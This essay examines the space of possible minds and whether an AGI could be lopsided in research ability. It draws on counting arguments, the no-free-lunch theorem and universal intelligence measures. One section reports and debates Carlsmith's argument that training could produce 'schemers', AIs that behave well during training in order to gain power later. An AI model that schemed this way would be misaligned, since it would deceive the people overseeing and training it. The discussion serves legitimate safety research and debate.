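# The space of possible minds and how far AGI could differ in its research abilities

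## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Mind design space is the set of all possible designs for a mind, and human minds make up a very small part of it. Many writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at about human level or better, expect systems with talents quite unlike ours because that space is so wide. For example, a machine might prove theorems better than any living mathematician but be unable to tell which theorems matter. Asked what to work on next, it might list thousands of true statements that are of no interest to mathematicians. Such a gap would be very odd in a human mathematician, whose work involves both choosing problems and proving theorems. The claim is that a machine need not have the human combination of abilities, so an AGI could be far better or far worse than people at some kinds of research.

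There is no universally accepted definition of "mind". In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) defines it as an intelligence that is actually running somewhere and has knowledge of its environment, and he excludes anything that cannot interact with its surroundings. He also assumes materialism. If brains are physical systems, then software can in principle simulate one accurately, so he treats every mind as a program, a string of binary digits that needs a real or simulated machine to run it. On this view, a design is a blueprint, and a mind exists once the blueprint is running and has begun to learn, so identical twins share one blueprint but have two minds.

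A "space" of designs is the set of all possible designs, arranged so that similar ones are near each other and dissimilar ones are far apart. A space of abilities is different. Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, describes one with an axis for every conceivable ability, where each person or machine is a point whose coordinates record how much of each ability it has. Designs can differ without differing in which problems they solve. For example, adding a pause of one nanosecond after every step of a program gives one new design, a pause of two nanoseconds gives another, and so on, but they all solve the same problems at different speeds. The claim about research concerns abilities, so a difference in design supports it only if it changes what the system can do.

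### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Aaron Sloman set out the idea in 1984, in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. By Yampolskiy's account, Sloman began by observing that "behaving systems" include more than one sort of mind. He thought the space had discontinuities, rather than being a smooth continuum or having a single line between minds and everything else. His list of dimensions helps explain why. It includes whether a system can draw logical inferences, whether its program is fixed or reprogrammable, and whether it acts on a goal at once or can put the goal off. Some of these may vary by degree, but others look more like either-or differences, which leave gaps between possible designs.

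Sloman wanted to study minds at two levels. The first was a descriptive survey of what different minds can do. The second was an exploratory study of virtual machines, which are defined by the operations they carry out and not by their hardware, to find which of their properties explain the abilities in the survey. Recording the theorem prover's uneven abilities belongs to the first level, and the harder job of working out what sort of machine would have them belongs to the second.

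In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pictured the idea as a map. All humans fit inside a tiny dot. The dot lies within an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than us but would still be people in our sense. A wider region around the ellipse contains posthuman minds, meaning anything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the map contains minds-in-general, including AIs too strange to count even as posthuman. The whole map is part of a larger space of optimisation processes, which produce complex, well-fitted things whether or not they involve thinking. Natural selection is in this larger space but outside the region of minds.

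This is a sketch, not based on measurements. The essay draws a circle of transhumans around the humans. In a book chapter from the same year, which Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky made that circle all biological life instead. He argued that "human" names a natural class, because we all have the same brain architecture, but "AI" does not, because one AI design could differ from another by more than a person differs from a petunia. He therefore told readers to resist saying that all minds do something, or that none do, and supported this advice with a count of the possible designs.

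Some of those readers objected. One asked what counted as a mind, since Yudkowsky had included human brains, excluded natural selection, and left AIXI undecided (AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run). Phil Goetz objected to the petunia comparison. Yudkowsky had cited ATP synthase, a molecular machine that people, plants and bacteria share and that has barely changed in two billion years. Goetz answered that ATP synthase is a building block, and that one can infer little about a finished object from its building blocks. Every English document contains the word "the", but *Hamlet* is nothing like a restaurant menu. Goetz agreed that the space of minds is very large. His objection still matters because two systems with the same low-level parts may have very different abilities, and two systems with different parts may have similar ones.

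A decade later, Murray Shanahan (2018) took up Sloman's phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds*. Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who also worked at the AI company DeepMind, includes in the space every biological mind on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and the whole range of AIs that people might build. He was interested in consciousness, and he thought a machine could have some of the things we call consciousness without others that tend to accompany them in humans. For example, we can imagine an AI that is clearly aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. The theorem prover with no taste applies the same idea to research, by supposing that abilities people have together could occur separately. But imagining such a machine doesn't show that it is possible, and Shanahan offered his only as something we can imagine.

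He also described a real system that reached a familiar result in a strange way. DQN, an early DeepMind program that learned Atari games from scratch, was useless at Space Invaders for hours while he watched, but eventually became very good. Even then, it did not seem to him to understand the game as people do, in terms of objects and simple rules about what follows what, and the final score alone would not have revealed this.

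### Why people resemble one another

Yudkowsky's map shows all human minds as a small dot, even though people don't seem especially alike to each other. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) gave a detailed genetic argument for this similarity in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. A complex adaptation needs many genes to regulate its development, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If the necessary genes varied much from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit the complete set, so complex adaptations can persist only where nearly everyone carries the genes for them. The remaining heritable differences are mostly quantitative, with people having a little more or less of some component of a shared design.

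Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) has a worked case. Suppose an adaptation has six interdependent parts, and each part needs a gene that has a frequency of 10 per cent in the population. If the six genes are independent of each other, the chance that all six come together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. The genes almost never meet, their carriers gain almost nothing, and selection does not spread them. Complex machinery therefore has to accumulate gene by gene: a gene that works only alongside another becomes a real advantage once the other is already common. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes, and concludes that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot. Einstein may have been lucky in a dozen small variations that happened to work well together.

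Several commenters thought this too strict. One pointed out that a gene that depends on another can spread even when only a fifth of the population has the other gene, as long as it does no harm alone, because selection in its favour is then five times weaker but still present. Some variants also do well because they are rare, and these never take over or die out. Another commenter said that perhaps 2 per cent of people are face-blind and hide it by developing workarounds. These are fair corrections to the word "universal", but the exceptions seem far from amounting to a different kind of brain. Face-blindness does show that one specific ability can be weak or missing in an otherwise ordinary person.

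Yudkowsky told one reader that the principle does not hold for human artifacts, because a designer can change many parts at once and so make large jumps through design space. This is the main reason to think that AIs could lie far outside the dot. People inside the dot can still have different talents. A topologist and a novelist, for example, have almost the same design but could not do each other's jobs. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology from manifest psychology, and the same innate mechanisms, given different experience, produce very different adults.

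### AGI, research ability and ability profiles

The definition of AGI above leaves open whether "most kinds of intellectual work" includes running a laboratory. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, uses a narrower term, "STEM-level AGI", for a system with the underlying mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. He points out that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), even though our ancestors were under no selection pressure to do either. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), he adds that a particular STEM-level AGI could still be unable to do physics, for the same reasons that many smart people cannot, such as never having studied it. A comment on that essay puts the threshold at "fully doing science", which includes designing physical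 experiments, operating equipment and coming up with new ideas that turn out to be true, but need not reach Nobel level.

These definitions limit how odd an AGI can be. A system that could never learn to tell an important theorem from a trivial one would have trouble "fully doing science", and might not count as a STEM-level AGI, however well it proved theorems. A system that has the machinery but lacks practice would count. So the definition sets a rough minimum for the machinery and no upper limit on any ability. When someone predicts that an AGI will be far worse than people at some part of research, one has to check whether the definition in use allows that.

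Research ability means how well a system does the tasks that make up research: choosing questions, forming hypotheses, proving, building, testing, and judging results. An ability profile lists the system's level on each of *n* tasks, (*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ), which is Havel's point in ability space. An overall score reduces this list to one number, which can hide large differences between systems. On a ten-point scale, for example, the theorem prover might get 10 for proving and 1 for choosing problems, while a second system gets 5.5 for both. Their averages are equal, but they are suited to entirely different jobs.

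Real abilities can't always be measured on such a scale. Havel allowed for axes that only rank abilities as "better" or "worse", and for others that only record whether an ability is present. On these axes, averages are meaningless and "far better" is hard to define, so most discussions compare AI with people instead. J. Storrs Hall's labels, which Yampolskiy lists, make this kind of comparison. Hall calls an AI diahuman if it has human-level capacities in some areas but is not a general intelligence, and allohuman if it is as capable as humans but in different areas. The theorem prover could be either, depending on what else it can do.

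The human abilities against which we measure AGI are themselves uneven. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that fully general minds would be as good at coding as at running or throwing things, and that we plainly are not. The essay disputes his reading, arguing that evolution gave humans a general learning process biased towards skills that mattered for survival, rather than the skills themselves. Both sides accept that human abilities are uneven but disagree about why. Bensinger adds that people can barely multiply smallish multi-digit numbers in their heads, a strange weakness in a species that does mathematics. A machine that matched us on every task would be uneven in the same ways, and one whose abilities were even by some other measure would seem uneven compared with us.

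### Possible, likely and first

Arguments from mind design space often fail to distinguish three claims about a system with an unusual mix of research abilities: that it is possible, that people are likely to build it, and that the first AGI will be like it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Possibility is the weakest of these. Yudkowsky meant possibility when he wrote that, for almost any logically consistent property one can imagine, the space contains at least one mind that has it. A single working example would prove that a given profile is possible. Chess programs such as Stockfish show that software can beat everyone at one task and be useless at nearly all others, but Stockfish is nowhere near an AGI. The question here is whether a design could be general enough to count as AGI and still have a research profile far from the human one.

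Saying that people are likely to build such a system requires some idea of how probable different designs are, which depends on what developers want and how they pursue it. *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an argument of this kind. It calls "idiot savant" AIs plausible and even likely, arguing that development removes flaws that hurt a system in its own domain but not flaws elsewhere. The chess champion Bobby Fischer, for example, believed in wild conspiracies, and this did not hurt his chess. Because the argument is about development, it would be just as strong if the space of possible minds were small. An obvious reply, which appears alongside the argument, is that developers may well train an AGI on strategic planning, dealing with people and controlling physical systems, which would leave little outside its domain.

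Bensinger separates the question of whether a narrow system is possible from whether it will come before a general one. He suspects that in principle one could build a narrow system that performs open-heart surgery in a messy, ordinary operating theatre, or that matches smart humans across all the work of a single science, without the machinery to reason about the other sciences. In practice, he very strongly expects people to find general reasoners that can do these jobs before they work out how to build the narrow systems. Someone else could hold that the theorem prover with no taste will certainly exist one day, because a mathematics department will want one, but that it will arrive long after a more balanced AGI. Alternatively, the first AGI could be badly lopsided and its successors much less so, as developers find the gaps and fill them.

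## How large the space is and what its size can prove

Yudkowsky based his warning about generalisations on arithmetic. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* considers only the minds that one could specify in a trillion bits or less. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible specifications, so a trillion bits allow about 2 to the power of a trillion. A universal claim, such as "all minds do X", therefore has that many chances to be false, while an existence claim, such as "at least one mind does X", has that many chances to be true.

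*Mind design space is wide*, an article on Arbital, a former website about mathematics and AI alignment, makes the same argument with a smaller number. It assumes that designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices. *n* such choices give 2ⁿ possible designs, so ten choices give 1,024. For a billion choices, the number of designs has 301,029,996 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

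"Every AGI that proves hard theorems can also tell which theorems matter" is a universal claim, so a single AGI that proves hard theorems but can't tell which ones matter would refute it. The number of possible minds seems to make the claim very risky, and to make it almost certain that such an AGI exists somewhere in the space.

### Infinitely many minds, many of them alike

Yampolskiy sets no limit on how long the string encoding a mind can be. If every mind is a string of binary digits, then every mind is also a whole number. In principle, one could list all minds by going through the whole numbers in order and keeping each one that encodes a mind. The list never ends, but every mind has a definite place on it, which is what "countably infinite" means.

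To show that the list never ends, he imagines a mind whose favourite number is *N*, copies it, and changes the copy's favourite number to *N* + 1. Each repetition gives a new mind. He gets the same result from the time delays described earlier and from adding more and more sensors or manipulators to one design.

These arguments show that there are infinitely many minds, but not that those minds vary much. Two minds that differ only in their favourite number would do equally good research. A delay changes only a mind's speed, although Yampolskiy notes that faster minds would dominate slower ones, and a mathematician who needed a thousand years for each lemma would prove very little. Extra sensors matter more, because a machine with a microscope can do experiments that a blind one can't, although a millionth thermometer would add very little.

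A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that replacing any circuit in a mind with an algorithm that gives the same outputs for the same inputs produces a functionally identical mind. Another commenter answered that the replacement may be hopelessly slow in practice. Still, a huge number of designs could share a single ability profile. The finite count of minds also includes duplicates. If a mind uses only half of its trillion bits and never reads the rest, the unread bits can have any values, so the count includes this one mind 2 to the power of 500 billion times.

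Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computation, also rules out any general procedure for picking the good researchers from the list. No such procedure can tell from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and intelligence and research ability are both properties of this kind. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the check for intelligence, but this would miss any mind too slow to show its intelligence in time.

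### Why a count is not a probability

The word "chances" suggests a lottery with 2ⁿ tickets. Suppose that each design had the same small probability *p* of having some property, independently of the others. The probability that none of *N* designs had it would then be (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For an *N* with 301 million digits, this is practically zero even if *p* is as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the designs were independent in this way, the size of the space would almost prove that at least one of them had the property.

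The programs in this space are not independent draws, because their properties follow from their code and the laws of logic, and one law can settle a claim about all of them at once. A commenter on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* gave the example of the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. The claim that no mind of a trillion bits solves the halting problem is therefore true, even though it has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. For similar reasons, no AGI could settle every statement of arithmetic, however good it was at proofs.

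The commenter thought the argument worked only for properties that correspond to one particular bit. If the property is "the seventh bit is a 1", exactly half the designs have it. Research abilities instead depend on many bits working together.

Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had limited his claim to "almost any kind of logically consistent property". This limit weakens the claim a lot. If finding deep proofs turned out to require a sense of which intermediate results are important, a superb prover without that sense would not be a consistent design, and the space of possible minds would not contain one, however large it was. Much of the disagreement is about whether abilities depend on each other in this way.

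Even when designs with a property exist, their number says little about how common they are. Take Arbital's billion choices, and suppose that some property needs 1,000 of them to go one particular way. The other 999,999,000 choices can go either way, so 2^(10⁹ − 1000) designs have the property. This number has 301,029,695 digits. As a share of all the designs, however, it is

2^(10⁹ − 1000) ÷ 2^(10⁹) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁰¹.

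Finding a design with the property by drawing uniformly at random would take about 10³⁰¹ draws on average. An enormous number of designs have the property, but they are a tiny fraction of the total.

The size of the space also doesn't prove that people could never build one. The figure of 10⁻³⁰¹ treats each of the 1,000 choices as the toss of a fair coin. Suppose instead that the developers get each choice right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that they get all of them right is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, even though the set of possible designs is the same.

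### The weighting over designs

To get a probability, one needs a weighting, which assigns a probability to each design. The minds on Yampolskiy's infinite list can't all be equally probable, because probabilities must add up to 1. If every mind had the same probability above zero, the total would be infinite, and if every mind had a probability of zero, the total would be zero. Yampolskiy leaves the probability distribution of minds as a question for a new field he calls intellectology.

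Equal weights are possible on a finite list, but they give short programs almost no weight in total. Of all the strings of up to a trillion bits, about half have the full length, and about 99.9 per cent are within nine bits of it.

A common alternative favours short programs by giving a program of *L* bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. (The total stays finite as long as no program is the beginning of a longer one.) A single program of 100 bits then has as much weight as 2⁹⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits. To use unrealistically small numbers, if the shortest program for a balanced researcher has 1,000 bits and making it lopsided takes another 20, the balanced program is about a million times more probable. But if the lopsided program is a bare theorem prover, and making it balanced takes 20 more bits to add a sense of importance, the lopsided program is about a million times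 more probable. The result depends on which program is shorter, and the size of the space doesn't determine that.

For some questions there isn't even a single natural way to make the weights equal. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety*, from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone picks a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

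- If one picks the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If one picks a random point along a radius, and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If one picks the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the probability is 1/4.

The methods disagree because each treats something different as equally likely, and "at random" has no definite meaning until someone says how to sample. The same is true of "a random mind". One could choose at random among programs, neural network settings or ability profiles, and the lopsided researchers might be common in one case and rare in another.

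### Most programs do no research

Under equal weights, almost everything in the space would be useless. David Manheim works this out for simple economic agents in *Most Minds are Irrational* (2024). Suppose an agent compares every pair of *k* items and prefers one item in each pair. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2) possible sets of preferences. A rational agent must at least avoid circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because a trader could exploit them to take its money repeatedly. Only the *k*! sets that put all the items in a single order avoid such circles, where *k*! is *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1.

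| Items | Possible sets of preferences | Sets without circles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

He makes a similar calculation for chess, using Claude Shannon's estimate that a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each turn of a 40-move game. If only one of them is best each time, a player who picks among them at random plays perfectly with probability (1/30)⁴⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶⁰. A comment on the essay mentions Brutus RND, a real program that picks its legal moves at random. It has a rating of 255 and only occasionally beats some of the worst amateur programs.

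Manheim acknowledges that the preference result depends on how he defined the space. If he had counted only orderings of the items, every agent would have been rational by definition. He thinks the chess result is more robust, because nobody can restrict the space to perfect players when solving chess is computationally infeasible. In the most general case, he says, nobody can compute the share of programs that ever finish and produce an output. He also points out that we want to know about the likely or plausible agents, not just the full space.

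Research seems at least as demanding as chess. To state a valid proof, a program has to produce a very particular series of symbols, and with equal weights nearly every program would print nonsense, crash or run for ever. If the contents of the whole space were a guide to what an AGI will be like, we should expect an AGI to do no useful research, which contradicts the definition of AGI. So the useless programs have to be set aside, and the comparison is between AGIs only:

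probability that an AGI is lopsided = total weight of lopsided AGIs ÷ total weight of all AGIs.

The fraction of AGIs that are lopsided does not depend on the size of the whole space. Suppose certain design choices are needed to make an AGI, and 1,000 more to make it balanced. If every design counts equally, nearly all AGIs are then lopsided. If the 1,000 extra choices are instead needed to make an AGI lopsided, nearly all are balanced. Both results hold whether the remaining choices number a billion or a trillion.

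The fraction also needs a clear boundary around what we are counting, and several readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that he had given one. One suggested dropping the word "mind" because it only caused confusion. Another asked when he would give a reason to believe that the space exists. A third answered that it exists in the same sense as the set of all whole numbers, as a natural and useful abstraction. This seems a good reply to the worry about existence, but it doesn't settle the boundary, because we don't know exactly what counts as a mind or an AGI, as we do with whole numbers. A single clear example can establish that something is possible even if the boundary is vague, but a percentage is harder to defend because moving the boundary changes the total.

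### The dispute over scheming

AI safety researchers have argued about the same inference in a different setting. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training might produce "schemers", AIs that behave well in training in order to get power later. He argues that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any ambitious goal, because behaving well in training would help it pursue any of them. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

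He finds a hazier version of this argument more convincing: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them. He concedes that this version is "not especially principled". He also thinks much of the overall case for expecting schemers depends on some form of counting.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody about overfitting, where a system memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. They use a neural network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add numbers of up to four digits. With 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network trained on only 992 of the pairs. About 10^430,096,561 of the possible assignments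 get all 992 right, and almost all of those assignments fail on the remaining pairs. By counting alone, we would expect the network to have learned one of the failing assignments, but it generalised to sums it had not seen.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that neural networks can represent the useless assignments. The experimenters rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. There are huge numbers of these bad networks, and their settings are usually close to those of good ones, but ordinary training still doesn't produce them.

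Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome the same probability without a reason to favour any. Dice fit the rule only because people make them that way. Applied to the angles at which a die can come to rest, the rule would predict that dice often end up balanced on a corner. They conclude that AIs have perhaps a 0.1 per cent chance, or less, of becoming schemers spontaneously, but that figure also depends on claims about what goals are and what neural networks learn easily. The parody shows only that one can't infer a probability from a count, so the probability is still unknown and could be high.

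The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected counting argument in the comments. One commenter explained that simpler functions correspond to more networks, so someone who counts networks instead of functions should expect training to find simple patterns that generalise. Another commenter therefore called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". Suppose a toy machine reads 10-bit strings but ignores whatever comes after the end of a program. A 3-bit program leaves 7 bits free, so it appears in 128 of the 1,024 strings, while an 8-bit program appears in only 4. Weighting all strings equally therefore gives short programs more weight.

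A sceptical reader asked what counting still contributes once simplicity sets the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, a guess near 0.6 is very likely to be right, even though nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong. The reply was that some weighting is always needed, but that AIs end up with goals unlike ours under every reasonable one. I find this a much better argument, but it depends on a claim about all reasonable weightings, which a long list of bad goals is not enough to support.

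In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to a creationist one. Creationists argue that a random search could not have found the useful proteins because they are only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The fraction may well be tiny, but natural selection doesn't pick proteins at random, because it keeps small improvements and builds on them.

In a similar exchange in the comments on *counting arguments in ai safety*, a commenter imagined trying every possible setting of a gigantic neural network and argued that only a tiny share of the resulting superintelligences would be friendly. The essay's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse, very few would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet clever animals with legs are common because evolution selects for legs. The author still considers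 counting arguments some evidence, but thinks they should carry less weight the further they are from how people actually train AI systems.

Training scores alone can't separate Carlsmith's schemers from honest systems, because both score about equally well. A weak research ability is easier to detect than a schemer's goals. A machine that is bad at choosing problems will score badly whenever its developers test that ability, and they can then train it to do better. The comparison with scheming is closer for abilities that nobody knows how to test, which may include judging which theorems matter.

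### Where the burden of proof lies

The claim that no AGI could be brilliant at proofs and hopeless at choosing problems is a claim about every possible AGI design. Establishing it requires an argument that covers all of them, just as Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem covers every program. A thousand examples of researchers who are good at both would not be enough, especially if all of them were human. Yudkowsky suspects that people often skip the general argument because they imagine themselves in the machine's place, think of reasons why they wouldn't behave that way, and conclude that no mind could.

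One can also protect a claim about all minds by refusing to call any counterexample a mind. Yudkowsky says he has seen people try this. With AGI the move is sometimes legitimate, because the definition does require a broad range of abilities. But then the claim is about how someone uses the word "AGI", and a machine with lopsided abilities is just as possible under another name.

People who expect AGI to be strange bear the same burden. "Every AGI will have a research profile unlike ours" and "every AGI will be far better than people at designing experiments" are also universal claims, and an accurate simulation of a human mathematician's brain would refute the first.

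Existence claims, which say that some possible AGI has a particular strength or weakness, are easier to defend, but the number of possible minds is not enough to prove them. A weakness can easily be constructed by taking a capable all-round system and adding a filter that scrambles its answers to any question about which problems matter. The result is a good prover that gives terrible advice, although it still contains the machinery for giving good advice. No equally simple change would make a system far better than every human mathematician, so the claim that some AGI would be far better needs other support.

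Arbital allows for claims about what most designs are like. It adds that if we dislike a property that usually holds, we may be able to find a special design that lacks it. Someone could accept this and still predict that nearly every AGI people build will be a fairly balanced researcher. The existence of a theorem prover with no research taste among the 2ⁿ designs would not refute that prediction.

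## Whether one design can be best at every problem

The number of possible designs doesn't settle whether an AGI must be better at some problems than others. A theorem about search appears to show that it must, because it implies that all problem-solving methods are equally good on average. If this applied to research, a machine that beat people at proofs would have to be worse than them at something else.

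### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for a good value of an unknown function by probing one point after another. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that all such algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every function from one finite set to another, with each function given equal weight.

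A small example shows why. Suppose a chemist has three untested compounds, *a*, *b* and *c*, and each either works (1) or doesn't (0). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities, each a function from the three compounds to {0, 1}. The chemist tests one compound at a time and stops at the first success, or after all three have failed.

| Values of *a*, *b*, *c* | Tests in the order *a*, *b*, *c* | Tests in the order *c*, *b*, *a* |
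|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The other four orders also average 1.75. A chemist who chooses each test based on earlier results does no better. If *a* fails, four of the eight functions remain, and *b* and *c* each work in two of them, so the failure of *a* is no evidence about the other compounds. Giving all eight functions equal weight makes it impossible to learn from experience, so no order can have an advantage.

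*Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) points out that the theorem also assumes a search never returns to a point it has already tried. A forgetful chemist who always tests *a* twice before moving on needs 2.25 tests on average. Some researchers are therefore worse than others even when all eight functions are equally likely.

### Why structure breaks the tie

Now suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are increasing doses of one drug, and that if a dose works, every higher dose works too. That leaves only four functions: (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). A chemist who starts with the highest dose is never slower than one who starts with the lowest, and is sometimes faster. Across the four functions, starting with the highest dose takes 6 tests in total, an average of 1.5, while starting with the lowest takes 9, an average of 2.25.

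The theorem still holds over all eight functions, because on the four that the drug rules out, the chemist who starts at the top needs 8 tests and the other needs 5, which cancels the three tests saved. But this loss occurs only in cases that never come up.

Some restrictions preserve the tie. If exactly one of three unrelated compounds works, every order takes two tests on average, because swapping the compounds' names leaves the set of possibilities unchanged. Such symmetry is unusual. Of the 255 non-empty collections that can be formed from the eight functions, all six orders tie on only 15. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the conditions for a tie under any distribution of functions and concludes that we can't expect them to hold. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that, for functions of real numbers, the theorem holds only in a few extreme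 cases of little practical importance.

We can't learn which collection our world resembles by counting them, but the success of research is good evidence. If past results had no bearing on new cases, a trained chemist would do no better than someone picking compounds at random. A reader of *superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in The Intrinsic Perspective, made the same point about animals, saying that humans can be better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorem. So the theorem allows for general ability in a structured world, although it does mean that a learner's performance depends on how well its assumptions fit that world.

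### A score for every agent

One response is to replace the equal weights with weights that favour simple problems. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
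- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
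- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

*E* is infinite, so the weights can't all be equal, just as they couldn't for Yampolskiy's list of minds. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, the expected answer to an IQ test question about what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to judge agents across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

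The measure strongly favours breadth. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. The learner takes the most promising action 90 per cent of the time and a random action otherwise. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would rank, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

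The measure gives very little weight to hard problems, which is a serious drawback for comparing researchers. Because the weights add up to a finite total, the combined weight of all environments above a given level of complexity shrinks toward zero as that level rises. Two agents could therefore have almost identical scores even if only one can run a chemistry laboratory. The score also can't be calculated exactly, because K is not computable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) note that this makes it difficult to build a practical test.

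AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest possible average score by construction, but a less intelligent agent can still beat it on a particular problem. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and one who answers "No" doesn't. By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers "Yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and live.

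### What depends on the reference machine

An environment's complexity can differ between two reference machines by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. That difference matters little for compressing data, but complexity is an exponent in the formula for universal intelligence, so even a modest difference can greatly change an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent ones as long as the machines were simple.

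*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect could be. AIXI uses the same weights as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in, and Leike and Hutter construct weights that make it follow almost any policy. They take a computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and invent an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero for ever, an outcome they call "hell". They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight.

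The agent can't discover that it isn't in the hell environment, because that environment behaves just like an ordinary one as long as the agent obeys. In one version of the construction, the agent gives the hell environment a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, and everything else about 9 per cent, and these probabilities don't change while it obeys. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, disobeying is worth at most about 0.09. The agent therefore keeps obeying as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.1. Choosing different initial probabilities can lower this threshold to any value above zero.

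Suppose the policy predicts a sequence of bits and gets only every third one right. An AIXI with this prior would keep following the policy and earn a third of the possible reward, while guessing by coin toss would earn half on average.

Leike and Hutter derive several results about the scores:

- Whichever weights define the measure, some version of AIXI scores as close as one likes to the lowest possible score.
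- For any version of AIXI, there are weights that give it a score near 0 while the best agent scores near 1.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes as close as one likes to the top score under some weights.
- If the agent cares only about a finite number of steps, there are weights under which every policy is optimal.

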